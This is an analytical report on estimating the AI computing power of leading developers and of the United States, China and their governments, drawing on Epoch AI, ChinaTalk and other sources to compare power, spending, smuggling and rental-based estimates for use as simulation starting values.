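Using the $16.3 billion total instead would give only 1.09 million, which is closer to OpenAI's average fleet during 2025 than to its year-end fleet.

The spending estimate is within 6 percent of the power estimate, though its 90% interval is wider, at 1.14 to 2.41 million. The two estimates differ more for the end of 2024, at 506,000 H100-equivalents from spending and 384,000 from power. OpenAI's compute therefore grew 4.5-fold in 2025 according to the power estimates, but only 3.2-fold according to the spending estimates. Epoch AI prefers the power estimates because OpenAI disclosed its capacity at the end of each year, whereas estimating from spending requires inferring a year-end rate from annual totals.

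### The other four developers

The medians and intervals below come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), except in the SpaceXAI row, which uses the slightly higher figures from Epoch's methodology page.

| Developer | Median, end of 2025 | 90% interval | Weakest assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Its 1.9 GW is IT power |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | It uses 46 percent of Google's running chips |
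| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | OpenAI estimated its rival's power correctly |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | It uses 52 percent of Meta's running chips |
| SpaceXAI | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million | Most of a new block of chips was not yet running |

**Google DeepMind.** Google owned about 4.98 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, three quarters of them its own TPU chips. Epoch AI estimates that 69 percent were running, or 3.42 million. Google's finance chief has said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute serves Google Cloud, without specifying whether that means half of the power, money or computing speed. Cloud rents chips to outsiders but also runs Google DeepMind's Gemini models for business customers. Epoch AI assumes that DeepMind accounts for 35 percent of the cloud half and 57 percent of the internal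 half:

0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57% = 46%

The 35 and 57 percent figures are largely guesses. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training work alone takes about 40 percent of Google's compute, and adding the chips that run Gemini for consumers would push DeepMind's share above half. Alphabet, Google's parent, also spent $16.8 billion in 2025 on a budget line that is mostly shared AI research. That is nearly as much as the $19 billion OpenAI spent on research and development, and Google gets its compute more cheaply. But search, advertising, maps, translation and self-driving cars also need AI chips, which points to a lower share for DeepMind. Epoch AI's 90% interval for that share runs from 32 to 67 percent. If the share was above 51 percent, DeepMind had more compute than the median estimate for OpenAI, so this guess determines which of the two starts a simulation with more compute.

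**Meta Superintelligence Labs.** Meta owned 2.31 million H100-equivalents, of which about 1.72 million were running. Many of them run the systems that select posts and ads for Facebook and Instagram users. In mid-2025, industry analysts estimated that 50 to 60 percent of Meta's chips did this work, while SemiAnalysis estimated that the AI division received about half of the compute Meta added that year. Epoch AI chose 52 percent as the division's share, with an interval of 33 to 81 percent, and calls the choice "vibe-sy". It then added 91,000 H100-equivalents for chips rented from cloud companies, although there is a one-in-four chance that none of these were running yet.

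**SpaceXAI.** This estimate has the narrowest interval because SpaceX, now a listed company, has disclosed many of its chip numbers. Colossus 1, its first campus, had 200,000 Hopper and 30,000 Blackwell chips, equivalent to 276,000 H100s. The first block at Colossus 2 had 110,000 GB200s, equivalent to another 278,000 H100s. Smaller sites and rented chips add about 61,000 H100-equivalents, for a total of 615,000, the figure in Epoch AI's launch announcement. The methodology page gives 635,000 because that figure includes a one-in-three chance that part of a second block at Colossus 2 was running by December 31.

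**Anthropic.** Epoch AI starts from about 1.4 GW of power, a figure that comes from OpenAI. Epoch AI assumes that Amazon's Trainium2 chips drew 52 percent of this and that Nvidia and Google chips, which do more computing per watt, drew the rest. This mix averages 865 H100-equivalents per megawatt, for a total of 1.19 million. Raising the Trainium2 share from 20 to 80 percent lowers the total by only 15 percent, so an error in the power figure would matter much more than an error in the chip mix.

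The table's intervals leave out some of what Epoch AI knows about the ranking. If a modeller fits a bell curve on a logarithmic scale to each developer's interval and draws from each curve independently, Google DeepMind comes out ahead of OpenAI in about 38 percent of draws, which seems reasonable. Anthropic comes out ahead of OpenAI in about 8 percent, although Epoch AI considers it almost certain that Anthropic was well behind. OpenAI had raised about 50 percent more money, and OpenAI's estimates of both companies' power came from the same memo. If OpenAI was quoting facility power for itself, it was probably doing so for Anthropic too, and both estimates should fall together. Using the same power definition for both companies in each draw would preserve this connection.

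### Anthropic's power and spending figures conflict

In April 2026, OpenAI sent its investors a memo comparing its computing capacity with Anthropic's. *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* (Kim) gives the subject line as "Compute is the ballgame." Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI put its own 2025 capacity at 1.9 GW and Anthropic's at 1.4 GW, while both companies were preparing to go public. By these figures, Anthropic had 74 percent of OpenAI's capacity, but it reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2025, 42 percent of what OpenAI spent.

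OpenAI had an obvious reason to make its rival look small. If the memo was biased in that direction, Anthropic had more than 1.4 GW and the conflict with its spending is even worse. Epoch AI offers four possible explanations for the mismatch:

- Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year, so it paid for only a few months of it.
- Its chips cost less to rent, because many are Amazon's and Google's own designs.
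- Its chips do less computing per watt.
- The power and spending figures follow different accounting rules.

Anthropic's filings for its stock market listing, which came out after Epoch AI published its estimates, support the first explanation. According to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026), the company spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, somewhat more than the $6.8 billion in earlier reports, perhaps because the category is broader than cloud rental. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) gives $2.33 billion for the first half of that year, and Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, gives $4.38 billion for the first nine months. Subtraction yields the rest:

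| Period in 2025 | Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending |
|---|---|
| January to June | $2.33 billion |
| July to September | $2.05 billion |
| October to December | $2.95 billion |

Anthropic therefore spent 40 percent of its annual total in the last quarter. If OpenAI's spending grew smoothly, it spent about $5.5 billion in the same quarter, and Anthropic's share was 54 percent rather than 42, which closes part of the gap.

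Cheaper chips could account for much of the remainder. Epoch AI's median estimates put Anthropic's compute at 68 percent of OpenAI's, so the figures would be consistent if Anthropic paid about a fifth less per unit of compute. SemiAnalysis estimates that Google's TPUv7 costs 44 percent less per hour to own and run than a GB200 of similar speed, but nobody outside the companies knows how much of that saving Google passes on to Anthropic. Differences in computing per watt explain very little, because the two fleets differ by only about 3 percent on Epoch AI's figures. The accounting difference that outsiders can identify makes the figures harder to reconcile, because Anthropic's bill includes the chips that Amazon, Google and Microsoft use to serve its models to their own customers, while OpenAI's excludes the equivalent chips at Microsoft.

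The last quarter's spending, equivalent to $11.8 billion a year, also gives a new estimate of Anthropic's compute. At $1.30 to $1.60 per H100-equivalent-hour, the range that SemiAnalysis' price surveys from August 2025 imply for long rentals of Nvidia chips, that would pay for 840,000 to 1.04 million H100-equivalents. This estimate falls in the lower half of Epoch AI's interval and is probably a little low, because Anthropic pays less for its non-Nvidia chips and its fleet was still growing in December.

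Counting chips gives a minimum estimate of Anthropic's compute. In October 2025, *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that Anthropic was running Claude on a million Trainium2 chips, equivalent to about 656,000 H100s. Anthropic later confirmed that it used more than a million. It also rents large numbers of Nvidia and Google chips, so a total near 1 million H100-equivalents looks safe, but any estimate much above 1.2 million depends on the memo.

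Albergotti's report also shows that a count of data centers can easily miss a site. Amazon's chips for Anthropic were spread across Indiana, Mississippi and Pennsylvania, and nobody had previously reported the Pennsylvania site.

### Chips that companies have bought but not yet switched on

Estimates of the chips a company owns usually start from manufacturers' sales. Nvidia and Broadcom record a sale when they deliver the hardware, but the buyer may still have to assemble servers, ship them and install them in a data center. CoreWeave, a cloud company, disclosed in 2025 that installation took about three months, and by the end of that year it had cut the delay to weeks. Detailed evidence is scarce, so Epoch AI assumes a lag of half a quarter to two quarters, with a median of one quarter.

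When sales are growing fast, many chips are new, so assuming even a short lag before they start running removes a large share of them from the estimate of running chips. A lag of one quarter cuts Google's total from 4.98 million H100-equivalents to about 3.4 million. If DeepMind uses 46 percent of Google's running chips, it has about 2 million H100-equivalents with the shortest lag in Epoch AI's range and 1.26 million with the longest. The same uncertainty affects Meta but barely affects OpenAI or Anthropic, whose power figures already describe running capacity. A wrong lag therefore distorts comparisons of DeepMind and Meta with OpenAI and Anthropic.

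Even a correct average lag can give a wrong estimate of how many chips are running. Suppose that a third of all chips start work immediately, two thirds wait a year, and the total number sold triples annually to reach 20 million. Applying a one-year lag to every chip gives 6.7 million running chips. The actual number is 11.1 million, which is a third of the 20 million plus two thirds of the 6.7 million sold by a year earlier. Technical faults can also delay a whole generation of chips. In early 2025, overheating racks reportedly delayed many GB200 installations by months.

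Contracts come even earlier than sales. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal*, OpenAI announced that it had reached 10 GW of US capacity, but it had signed contracts for 3 GW of that in the previous 90 days. A modeller who used 10 GW as a starting value would give OpenAI about five times the capacity it had running at the end of 2025.

### Models that cloud partners serve

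Customers can use OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon. The cloud company owns the chips that run the models for these customers, and the developer may be unable to reassign those chips to other work. Whether they count toward the developer's compute depends on how that compute is defined.

Epoch AI follows each company's accounts when deciding which chips to count. Anthropic pays for this compute and records all of the revenue, so Epoch counts the chips, which made up roughly 10 percent of Anthropic's total in 2025. OpenAI did not pay for Microsoft's compute and received 20 percent of the revenue, so Epoch excludes those chips. Including them could raise OpenAI's total by up to about 25 percent. Since April 2026, OpenAI has received no share of that revenue.

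The table of medians therefore makes Anthropic look slightly closer to OpenAI than it would if both developers' compute were counted the same way. In the table, Anthropic has 68 percent of OpenAI's compute. Excluding the cloud partners' chips for both lowers this to about 61 percent, and including them for both could lower it to 55 percent. Excluding them makes more sense if compute in the simulation is used for research, since the developer can't redirect those chips. Including them is better if compute represents how many people use a developer's models.

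### Chips rented between rivals

In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 from SpaceX, along with part of Colossus 2, for $1.25 billion a month. Colossus 1 has about 280,000 H100-equivalents. SpaceX's fleet had grown to about 1.4 million by mid-2026, so the deal left SpaceXAI with about 1.1 million at most. Because SpaceXAI lost the compute that Anthropic gained, the gap between them changed by twice the amount rented. SpaceX also agreed to rent 110,000 chips to Google for $920 million a month from October 2026.

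Such deals make estimates based on spending unreliable. Anthropic pays SpaceX $15 billion a year. At $1.50 per H100-equivalent-hour, a typical price for a long contract in 2025, that would rent 1.14 million H100-equivalents, or four fifths of SpaceX's total compute. Anthropic is evidently paying far more than $1.50. If Google's 110,000 chips are Blackwells, as Epoch AI presumes, Google is paying about $4.50 per H100-equivalent-hour.

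The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Of this, $5 billion went on short-term capacity, which cost significantly more than its long contracts. If all the compute cost $1.50 per H100-equivalent hour, the quarter's spending implies an average of 3 million H100-equivalents. If the short-term capacity cost $4.50 per hour, it implies only 2 million. Estimating 2026 compute from spending therefore requires at least two prices.

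Developers can also lose compute they rent. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic's enlarged agreement with SpaceXAI could cost up to $120.5 billion into 2029 and should reach full capacity in December 2026. After initial periods that end in January and March 2027, either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. In a simulation with yearly turns, SpaceXAI could take back the chips in the middle of a race. Anthropic's contracts with Amazon and Google allow this only after a serious breach, so the rules could treat those chips as secure and SpaceXAI's as revocable.

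### Later evidence and the split between research and customers

Epoch AI's September 2026 estimates stop at the end of 2025, and the companies have grown rapidly since. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. Epoch AI expects OpenAI's compute to more than triple, because newer chips do more computing per dollar. It forecasts that SpaceX's Colossus 2 campus alone will reach about 1.8 million H100-equivalents by early 2027, though SpaceX rents some of its chips to other companies.

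Forecasts of Anthropic's compute differ widely. Kim reports that OpenAI, in its memo, predicted Anthropic would have 3 to 4 GW by the end of 2026. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites third-party forecasts of 5 to 6 GW each for Anthropic and OpenAI. At the 2025 rate of 865 H100-equivalents per megawatt, 3 to 6 GW would be 2.6 to 5.2 million H100-equivalents, and more efficient chips would raise both figures. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic's filing lists the types of chip the company uses but doesn't give their shares or any figure in gigawatts.

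The filing gives more detail about how the compute is used. Anthropic used at most 27 percent of its compute budget to serve paying customers in the first half of 2026 and at least 66 percent for training, research and internal use. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and serving users in 2025. If both splits held in the same year, a developer with Anthropic's split and 1.3 million H100-equivalents would have about as much compute for research as one with OpenAI's split and 1.7 million.

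The split between research and customers can also change within a day. Albergotti reported that Anthropic ran training on some of its Trainium2 chips in the evening and paused it during the day, when more customers were using Claude. A simulation can therefore let developers choose how to divide their compute each turn instead of giving them a fixed amount for each use.

### Developers' share of the world's compute

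Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025. If chips start running one quarter after they are sold, about 16 million were running by then, and the median estimates for the five developers add up to 38 percent of them. If the lag is two quarters, about 12 million were running. The longer lag also lowers the estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta, so the five developers' share rises only to about 47 percent. OpenAI had between 10 and 15 percent.

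The companies that own the most compute are not necessarily those that use the most. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI. Much of the compute that the five leading AI developers don't use goes to recommending content, running smaller companies' language models, and making images, audio and video.

The world's total compute limits how fast developers can grow in a simulation. Epoch AI illustrates this with two leading developers that together start with 20 percent of the world's compute and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent after five. Soon afterwards, they would need more chips than exist. A simulation that gives each developer its own growth rate should therefore check every turn that the developers' combined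 compute does not exceed the world's supply.

### DeepSeek and other Chinese developers

The running example includes DeepSeek, but Epoch AI's estimates cover only American developers so far. Epoch AI says this is because it knows the American industry better, and that it would in principle include the leading Chinese companies.

The four routes are harder to apply in China. Alibaba and ByteDance develop models inside large companies, so the parent-company route needs the same kind of guess as for Google and Meta. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs projection that Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance would together spend about $102 billion on AI infrastructure and related investment in 2026, compared with $764 billion for five American companies. This projection helps estimate what the parent companies can build, but is little help in estimating how much compute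 their AI teams can use.

Revenue is also a poor guide to compute. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 percent as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. But a wealthy parent company can buy far more compute than its AI revenue would cover, and cheap models with downloadable weights bring in little money however many people run them.

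Counting data centers inside China would miss chips that Chinese developers use elsewhere. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, has been accused of training partly on restricted American chips in countries such as Thailand. Heffernan reports that China's embassy called the accusations entirely unfounded. If the accusations are true, a count by country would assign some of the compute Moonshot used to Thailand.

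For DeepSeek, a modeller could begin with a clearly marked placeholder. Heffernan cites an IFP analysis that assumes a roughly 16-fold American advantage in training compute. Dividing OpenAI's 1.74 million H100-equivalents by 16 gives about 110,000. Because the ratio compares countries rather than individual developers, the modeller should also run the simulation with a value several times lower and one several times higher.

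## Estimating the compute of countries and their governments

A country's compute can mean the chips on its territory, the chips its companies own or rent anywhere, or the chips its government runs itself. The definition matters most for China, because Chinese companies rent much of their best hardware in other countries, such as Malaysia.

### Compute on a country's territory

Epoch AI estimates national shares mainly from customs records. 何 (2026) explains in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* ("The US alone holds over 70 percent of global AI compute, widening its gap with China") that the method works because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through packaging plants in Taiwan. Epoch then adds the chips China makes for itself. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of the compute supplied since 2022 ended up in the United States, about 10 percent in China, and about 18 percent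 in all other countries.

The American share has been rising. It was 60 to 63 percent in each year from 2022 to 2024, 72 percent in 2025 and 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that reproduces Epoch AI's figures. China received about 18 percent of the chips but only a tenth of the compute, so its average chip was about half as powerful as the average chip that went elsewhere.

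An older method is to list the large AI systems that researchers can find. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes a dataset of more than 500 such systems, in which the United States has about 75 percent of the total performance and China 15 percent. Britain, Germany and Japan, once leading supercomputing countries, have marginal shares. The Federal Reserve (2026), which uses Epoch AI's data on such systems, treats the Chinese figures as minimums because China discloses little. Even so, the list gives China a larger share than the customs records do, perhaps partly because it predates the American building boom of 2025 and 2026.

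Customs records have a different weakness because smugglers falsify them. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. A modeller who relied on the Malaysian records would assign about $3 billion of servers to the wrong country.

### Counting the chips that Chinese companies have

The compute owned by American companies is fairly easy to estimate. At the end of 2025, five American technology companies owned about 14.2 million H100-equivalents, or 71 percent of the world's AI compute. Adding SpaceXAI's 0.6 million gives a minimum of 14.8 million for the United States. Some of these chips are abroad, and some serve foreign customers.

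China takes more work. In April 2026, ChinaTalk published two estimates by analysts who did not compare numbers until they had finished. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Aqib Zakaria adds up four sources of supply:

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.35 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
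| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The companion article rounds the same total to 2.7 million. The first three rows, about 1.8 million, are chips inside China.

The lower and upper ends of the interval for the total are almost exactly the sums of the four lower ends and the four upper ends. That would be right if all four estimates were always too low or too high together. If their errors are independent, some will cancel out, and the 90% interval narrows to roughly 2.2 to 3.9 million.

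The estimate for legal imports is the most certain in the table, because the sellers are public companies that report their revenue. Nearly half of this compute comes from about 1.5 million H20s, Nvidia's weaker chips for China, which together count as 224,000 H100-equivalents. Zakaria notes that an H20 is arguably better than an H100 at running models. Counting each H20 as one H100 for that purpose would raise China's total from 2.8 million to 4.1 million H100-equivalents.

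Huawei made 78 percent of the compute in the Chinese-made row. Alibaba's chip subsidiary, T-Head, is second, with about 470,000 chips but only 70,500 H100-equivalents. Huawei is the only Chinese designer that Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers, so the world total of 20 million H100-equivalents leaves out about 200,000 from the others. The omitted chips account for 1 percent of the world's compute and 7 percent of China's.

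In a speech cited by a reader of the article, the Chinese government put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations per second). This equals 1.6 million H100s if the figure counts 16-bit operations, which is close to Zakaria's estimate of 1.8 million for chips inside China, but only 0.8 million if it counts 8-bit operations.

### Estimating smuggled compute

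Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher estimate for smuggling than Zakaria's, with a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 and a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of the compute inside China at the median and most of it at the upper end. The estimate combines two others, one based on chips leaving the legal supply chain and one based on the market for smuggled chips in China.

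For the first, Epoch AI listed cases from indictments and press investigations, which add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up almost 90 percent of this compute. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, a server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion of servers, or about 141,000 H100-equivalents. The other involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of only 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, which leaves 50,000 chips, or about 111,000 H100-equivalents, unaccounted for.

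Epoch AI then makes two kinds of correction. Some allegations may be false, and some diverted chips may never have reached China, so it discounts individual cases and takes a further 20 percent or so off the whole list. In the other direction, it assumes that the known cases are only about 25 percent of all diversion. In a simplified version, suppose the discounts for individual cases leave 170,000 H100-equivalents:

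170,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 = 544,000

The full model's median for this route is about 530,000.

The detection rate is the weakest number in the calculation. Epoch AI gives it a 90% interval of 10 to 80 percent in the main text, but 10 to 60 percent in a footnote. In the simplified version, a rate of 10 percent would give 1.36 million and 80 percent would give 170,000. The central value draws on estimates for tax evasion (25 percent) and corporate fraud (33 percent). Epoch AI argues that chip smugglers are easier to detect than many other criminals, because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. This supports choosing a higher rate than for drug smuggling, but doesn't establish how much higher.

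The second estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. It builds on earlier work by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 sellers, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. For example, 75 sellers with 1,600 chips each would sell 120,000 in a year. Some buyers arrange their own smuggling, so Epoch AI assumes that the sellers handle about 82 percent of the trade. Dividing by 0.82 raises the total in the example to 146,000. After including both years and adjusting for the stronger chips of 2025, the estimate has a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents and an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

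Epoch AI combines the routes by taking a random draw from each and averaging them, with more weight on the first. This treats the routes as independent, which narrows the interval to between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The true uncertainty is probably wider, because the routes are not fully independent. Some of the same chips probably appear in both, and both depend on what journalists and prosecutors found.

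Later evidence supports a large total. The $3 billion gap in Malaysian trade records would be about 170,000 H100-equivalents through that country alone at the prices in the Supermicro case, though some of these may be Megaspeed's missing chips. C4ADS (2026), which used six months of government records to trace diverted chips, says its count almost certainly understates the true volume. Using Epoch AI's median instead of Zakaria's would raise China's total from 2.8 million to about 3.05 million.

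### Huawei's output compared with Nvidia's

China's future supply of AI chips depends heavily on Huawei. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips in 2026, compared with 5.9 million for Nvidia. Nvidia's chips also have on average between six and seven times as much computing power, so Huawei's output in H100-equivalents is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's (880,000 compared with 23 million). Epoch AI bases this comparison on total processing performance, so the ratio isn't strictly comparable with ratios based on 8-bit speed.

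Huawei's main constraint is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that keeps an AI chip supplied with data. Epoch AI divides the 1.5 million chips by where their memory comes from:

| Memory | Huawei chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cheaper, slower memory instead of HBM | 750,000 |
| HBM from an older foreign stockpile or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese-made HBM | 240,000 |
| Newly smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

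Only the first and third rows can continue without foreign memory, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. A simulation that extends Huawei's recent growth would leave out this limit, because the stockpile helped shipments nearly double from 800,000 in 2025.

One of China's largest AI data centers illustrates the difference in chip quality. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site, in Inner Mongolia, has 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 MW of IT power. The power estimate is based partly on cooling equipment visible in satellite images. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) reports that SpaceX's Colossus 2 has about 14 times as much compute. Horinger gets about 476 H100-equivalents from each megawatt,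 roughly half of OpenAI's 890. A modeller who applied OpenAI's rate to Horinger would estimate 151,000 H100-equivalents, nearly twice Epoch AI's figure.

### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

US law stops Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's best chips, but until November 2026 they could generally rent the same chips in other countries. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a $1.2 billion deal that gave Tencent access to 15,000 B200s (equivalent to about 37,500 H100s) through a Japanese cloud company. Much of the new capacity in Southeast Asia is for Chinese customers with contracts of five to seven years.

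Nobody publishes a total. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, finds that it could lie anywhere between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The lower figure adds up the rentals that journalists and companies have reported. The upper figure starts from the 20 million sold worldwide and works down:

1. Leaving out companies that don't rent out chips, as well as sales to China, gives 16 million.
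2. Subtracting the capacity that American AI developers use leaves about 11 million.
3. Removing other buyers that are not cloud companies leaves about 9 million available to rent.

The 9 million is all the rentable compute in the world outside the leading American developers. China could use all of it only if no one outside China rented any. King thinks the true figure is probably near 670,000 if the reports are accurate. Zakaria's figure of 1.03 million is higher partly because he added a multiplier to account for undiscovered rentals.

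Zakaria also wrote that slow connections to China would prevent companies from using these chips for large-scale training. This is doubtful, because chips in a training run mostly exchange data inside the data center. ChinaTalk has since changed its view. Its *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* (November 2026) estimates that Chinese companies rent about 1.2 million H100-equivalents in clusters large enough to train leading models. That is a third of their compute for such training, and rented chips are about a fifth of China's total compute. If the 1.2 million includes nearly all rented chips, China's total is now around 6 million H100-equivalents.

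IFP's estimate for 2026 is lower. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* ("China gets round US sanctions through the cloud") reports that IFP puts China at 4.6 million H100-equivalents, including about 1 million rented ones, and forecasts 8.8 million for 2027, including 2.8 million rented. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* adds that IFP attributes a further fifth of China's supply to smuggling. These figures are not comparable with the world total of 20 million, which dates from the end of 2025, because Nvidia's output in 2026 alone would more than double that total.

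The forecast for 2027 may already be too high. The US government now requires a licence to supply chips to a foreign data center that gives Chinese companies access to more than about 760 H100s' worth of compute. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that the rule took effect on November 19, 2026, and that some existing providers need permission by February 17, 2027, to continue. Its effect depends on enforcement. The rule exempts chips that only run recommendation systems, and ByteDance, which is probably the main customer at the two largest sites in Malaysia, could say it uses them for this. Chinese companies can also still rent chips in data centers inside the United States.

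ChinaTalk estimates that by the end of 2028, China's compute for training leading models will be delayed by a little over a month for every 10 percent of its rented compute that the rule stops. A simulation that starts in 2027 should therefore count China's rented chips separately, so that American policy can reduce them.

### Estimating China's compute from its workloads

In the second of the two April articles, Nick Corvino approached the question from the other side. Writing for ChinaTalk, he estimated how much work China's AI chips do and then how many chips that work requires. The chain has four steps:

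1. Running models for users takes 237,000 H100-equivalents working continuously.
2. Only 55 percent of the chips set up for this are busy at any moment, so companies need 237,000 ÷ 0.55, or 431,000.
3. Training needs another 128,000, for a total of about 558,000.
4. Only 20 percent of China's whole fleet is working at any moment, so the fleet is 558,000 ÷ 0.20, or 2.8 million.

Business use is the largest part of the first step, at 50,000 H100-equivalents. Corvino started from OpenAI's disclosure that about 200 organisations each use more than a trillion tokens a year and about 9,000 use more than 10 billion. At 0.8 million tokens per H100-equivalent-hour, these organisations need at least 41,000 H100-equivalents. He then added a guess for other American providers and assumed that Chinese businesses use 40 percent as much.

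He estimated that 300 million casual users, each using 1,000 tokens a day, would need only about 1,000 H100-equivalents. At the rate he used for businesses, they would need nearly 16,000. Smaller models for casual users could explain some of the difference. Correcting the estimate would add only about 130,000 to the final total, far less than the effect of a small change in either utilisation rate.

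For training, Corvino started from the 2.788 million chip-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model and raised it by half because he assumed that Chinese developers understate their compute. He then estimated how many runs large companies, smaller developers and state bodies carry out, which gave 298 million H100-equivalent-hours a year. If training chips run for four months of the year at 80 percent utilisation, each provides 2,336 hours. Dividing 298 million by 2,336 gives the 128,000.

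The fourth step has a problem. Corvino defines the 20 percent as the share of all the chips China has bought that are doing anything at a given moment. By that definition, he should have divided the number of chips at work. For running models, this is the original 237,000. The training hours, spread over the whole year, average 34,000 more. The result is less than half of his:

(237,000 + 34,000) ÷ 0.20 = 1.36 million

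Dividing 558,000 instead counts idle chips twice, because the 55 percent already allows for quiet periods in chatbot use and the four-month assumption for gaps between training runs.

Dividing by both rates would make sense if the 20 percent were the share of chips in service, with the rest in transit, in reserve or awaiting installation. That would put four out of five Chinese chips out of service, whereas an installation delay of one quarter leaves only about one in five of the world's chips waiting. If 80 percent of China's chips were in service, the fleet would be about 700,000 H100-equivalents. Corvino's workloads are therefore consistent with a fleet of 0.7, 1.4 or 2.8 million H100-equivalents, depending on what the second rate means.

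The close match between the two articles is thus much weaker evidence than it looks. Even with Corvino's method, a utilisation rate of 10 percent gives 5.6 million chips and a rate of 30 percent gives 1.9 million, so he could have matched almost any plausible count. The two totals may also cover different chips, since Zakaria's includes 1.03 million rented ones, while Corvino's second rate applies to chips that China has bought.

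Zakaria's count is the better basis for a starting value, because other researchers can check and replace each of its parts, as Epoch AI has done for smuggling. Corvino's estimate is more useful as a rough minimum. If his workloads are about right, China needed at least 558,000 H100-equivalents to run them. If China had five times that many, either much of that compute sat idle or he missed much of what it was used for. He considers a large error most likely in surveillance and military use.

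### Compute that governments run themselves

In the dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, companies' share of total performance rose from 40 percent in 2019 to about 80 percent in 2025, while the share of governments and universities fell below 20 percent. The largest public system, the US government's El Capitan, had 22 percent of the performance of Colossus, then the largest company system. Colossus had about 200,000 H100-class chips, so El Capitan's performance was equivalent to about 44,000 of them.

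Even 20 percent is much too high an estimate of the US government's share of American compute. The United States had roughly 15 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and a fifth of that would be 3 million, more than OpenAI and Anthropic used together. The dataset probably overstates the public share because governments and universities tend to announce their supercomputers, while companies often don't disclose theirs. A modeller could start the US government at several times El Capitan's 44,000 H100-equivalents, to allow for other laboratories and secret systems, and test values up to a few hundred thousand.

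The Chinese government's own compute is harder to estimate. Corvino assigned a combined 45,000 continuously running H100-equivalents to surveillance, military-related and industrial AI, which would take about 82,000 chips at his 55 percent utilization rate. But his estimate includes private industry and leaves out training, and it is the one he trusts least. Government bodies may also use chips that others operate. The Carnegie Endowment reports that at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities have sought restricted American technology through foreign cloud services.

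These figures do not support a ratio between the two governments' compute. Applying the same public share to both countries would only reproduce the ratio between the countries' total compute. A simulation in which governments act separately from companies should give each government a small stock of its own compute, with any additional compute coming from its legal power to direct private compute.

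### The American advantage under each definition

China looks strongest when the count includes rented chips, which add more than half to the total that Chinese companies own. It looks weakest in comparisons of new production, such as IFP's 21-fold and 49-fold advantages over China. These ratios suit a simulation's rule for how fast each side's compute grows, but would exaggerate the gap if used as starting values.

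The table's American figure for compute that companies own or rent is an upper bound, because it includes every chip in the world that Chinese companies do not use. The bracketed ranges come from Zakaria's intervals for China and exclude any uncertainty in the American figures.

| Definition | United States | China | US-to-China ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the country's territory, supplied from 2022 to mid-2026 | 72% of the world's compute | About 10% | 7 to 1 |
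| On the country's territory, large known systems in early 2025 | 75% | 15% | 5 to 1 |
| Owned by its companies, end of 2025 | At least 14.8 million | 1.8 million | At least 8 to 1 (5 to 13) |
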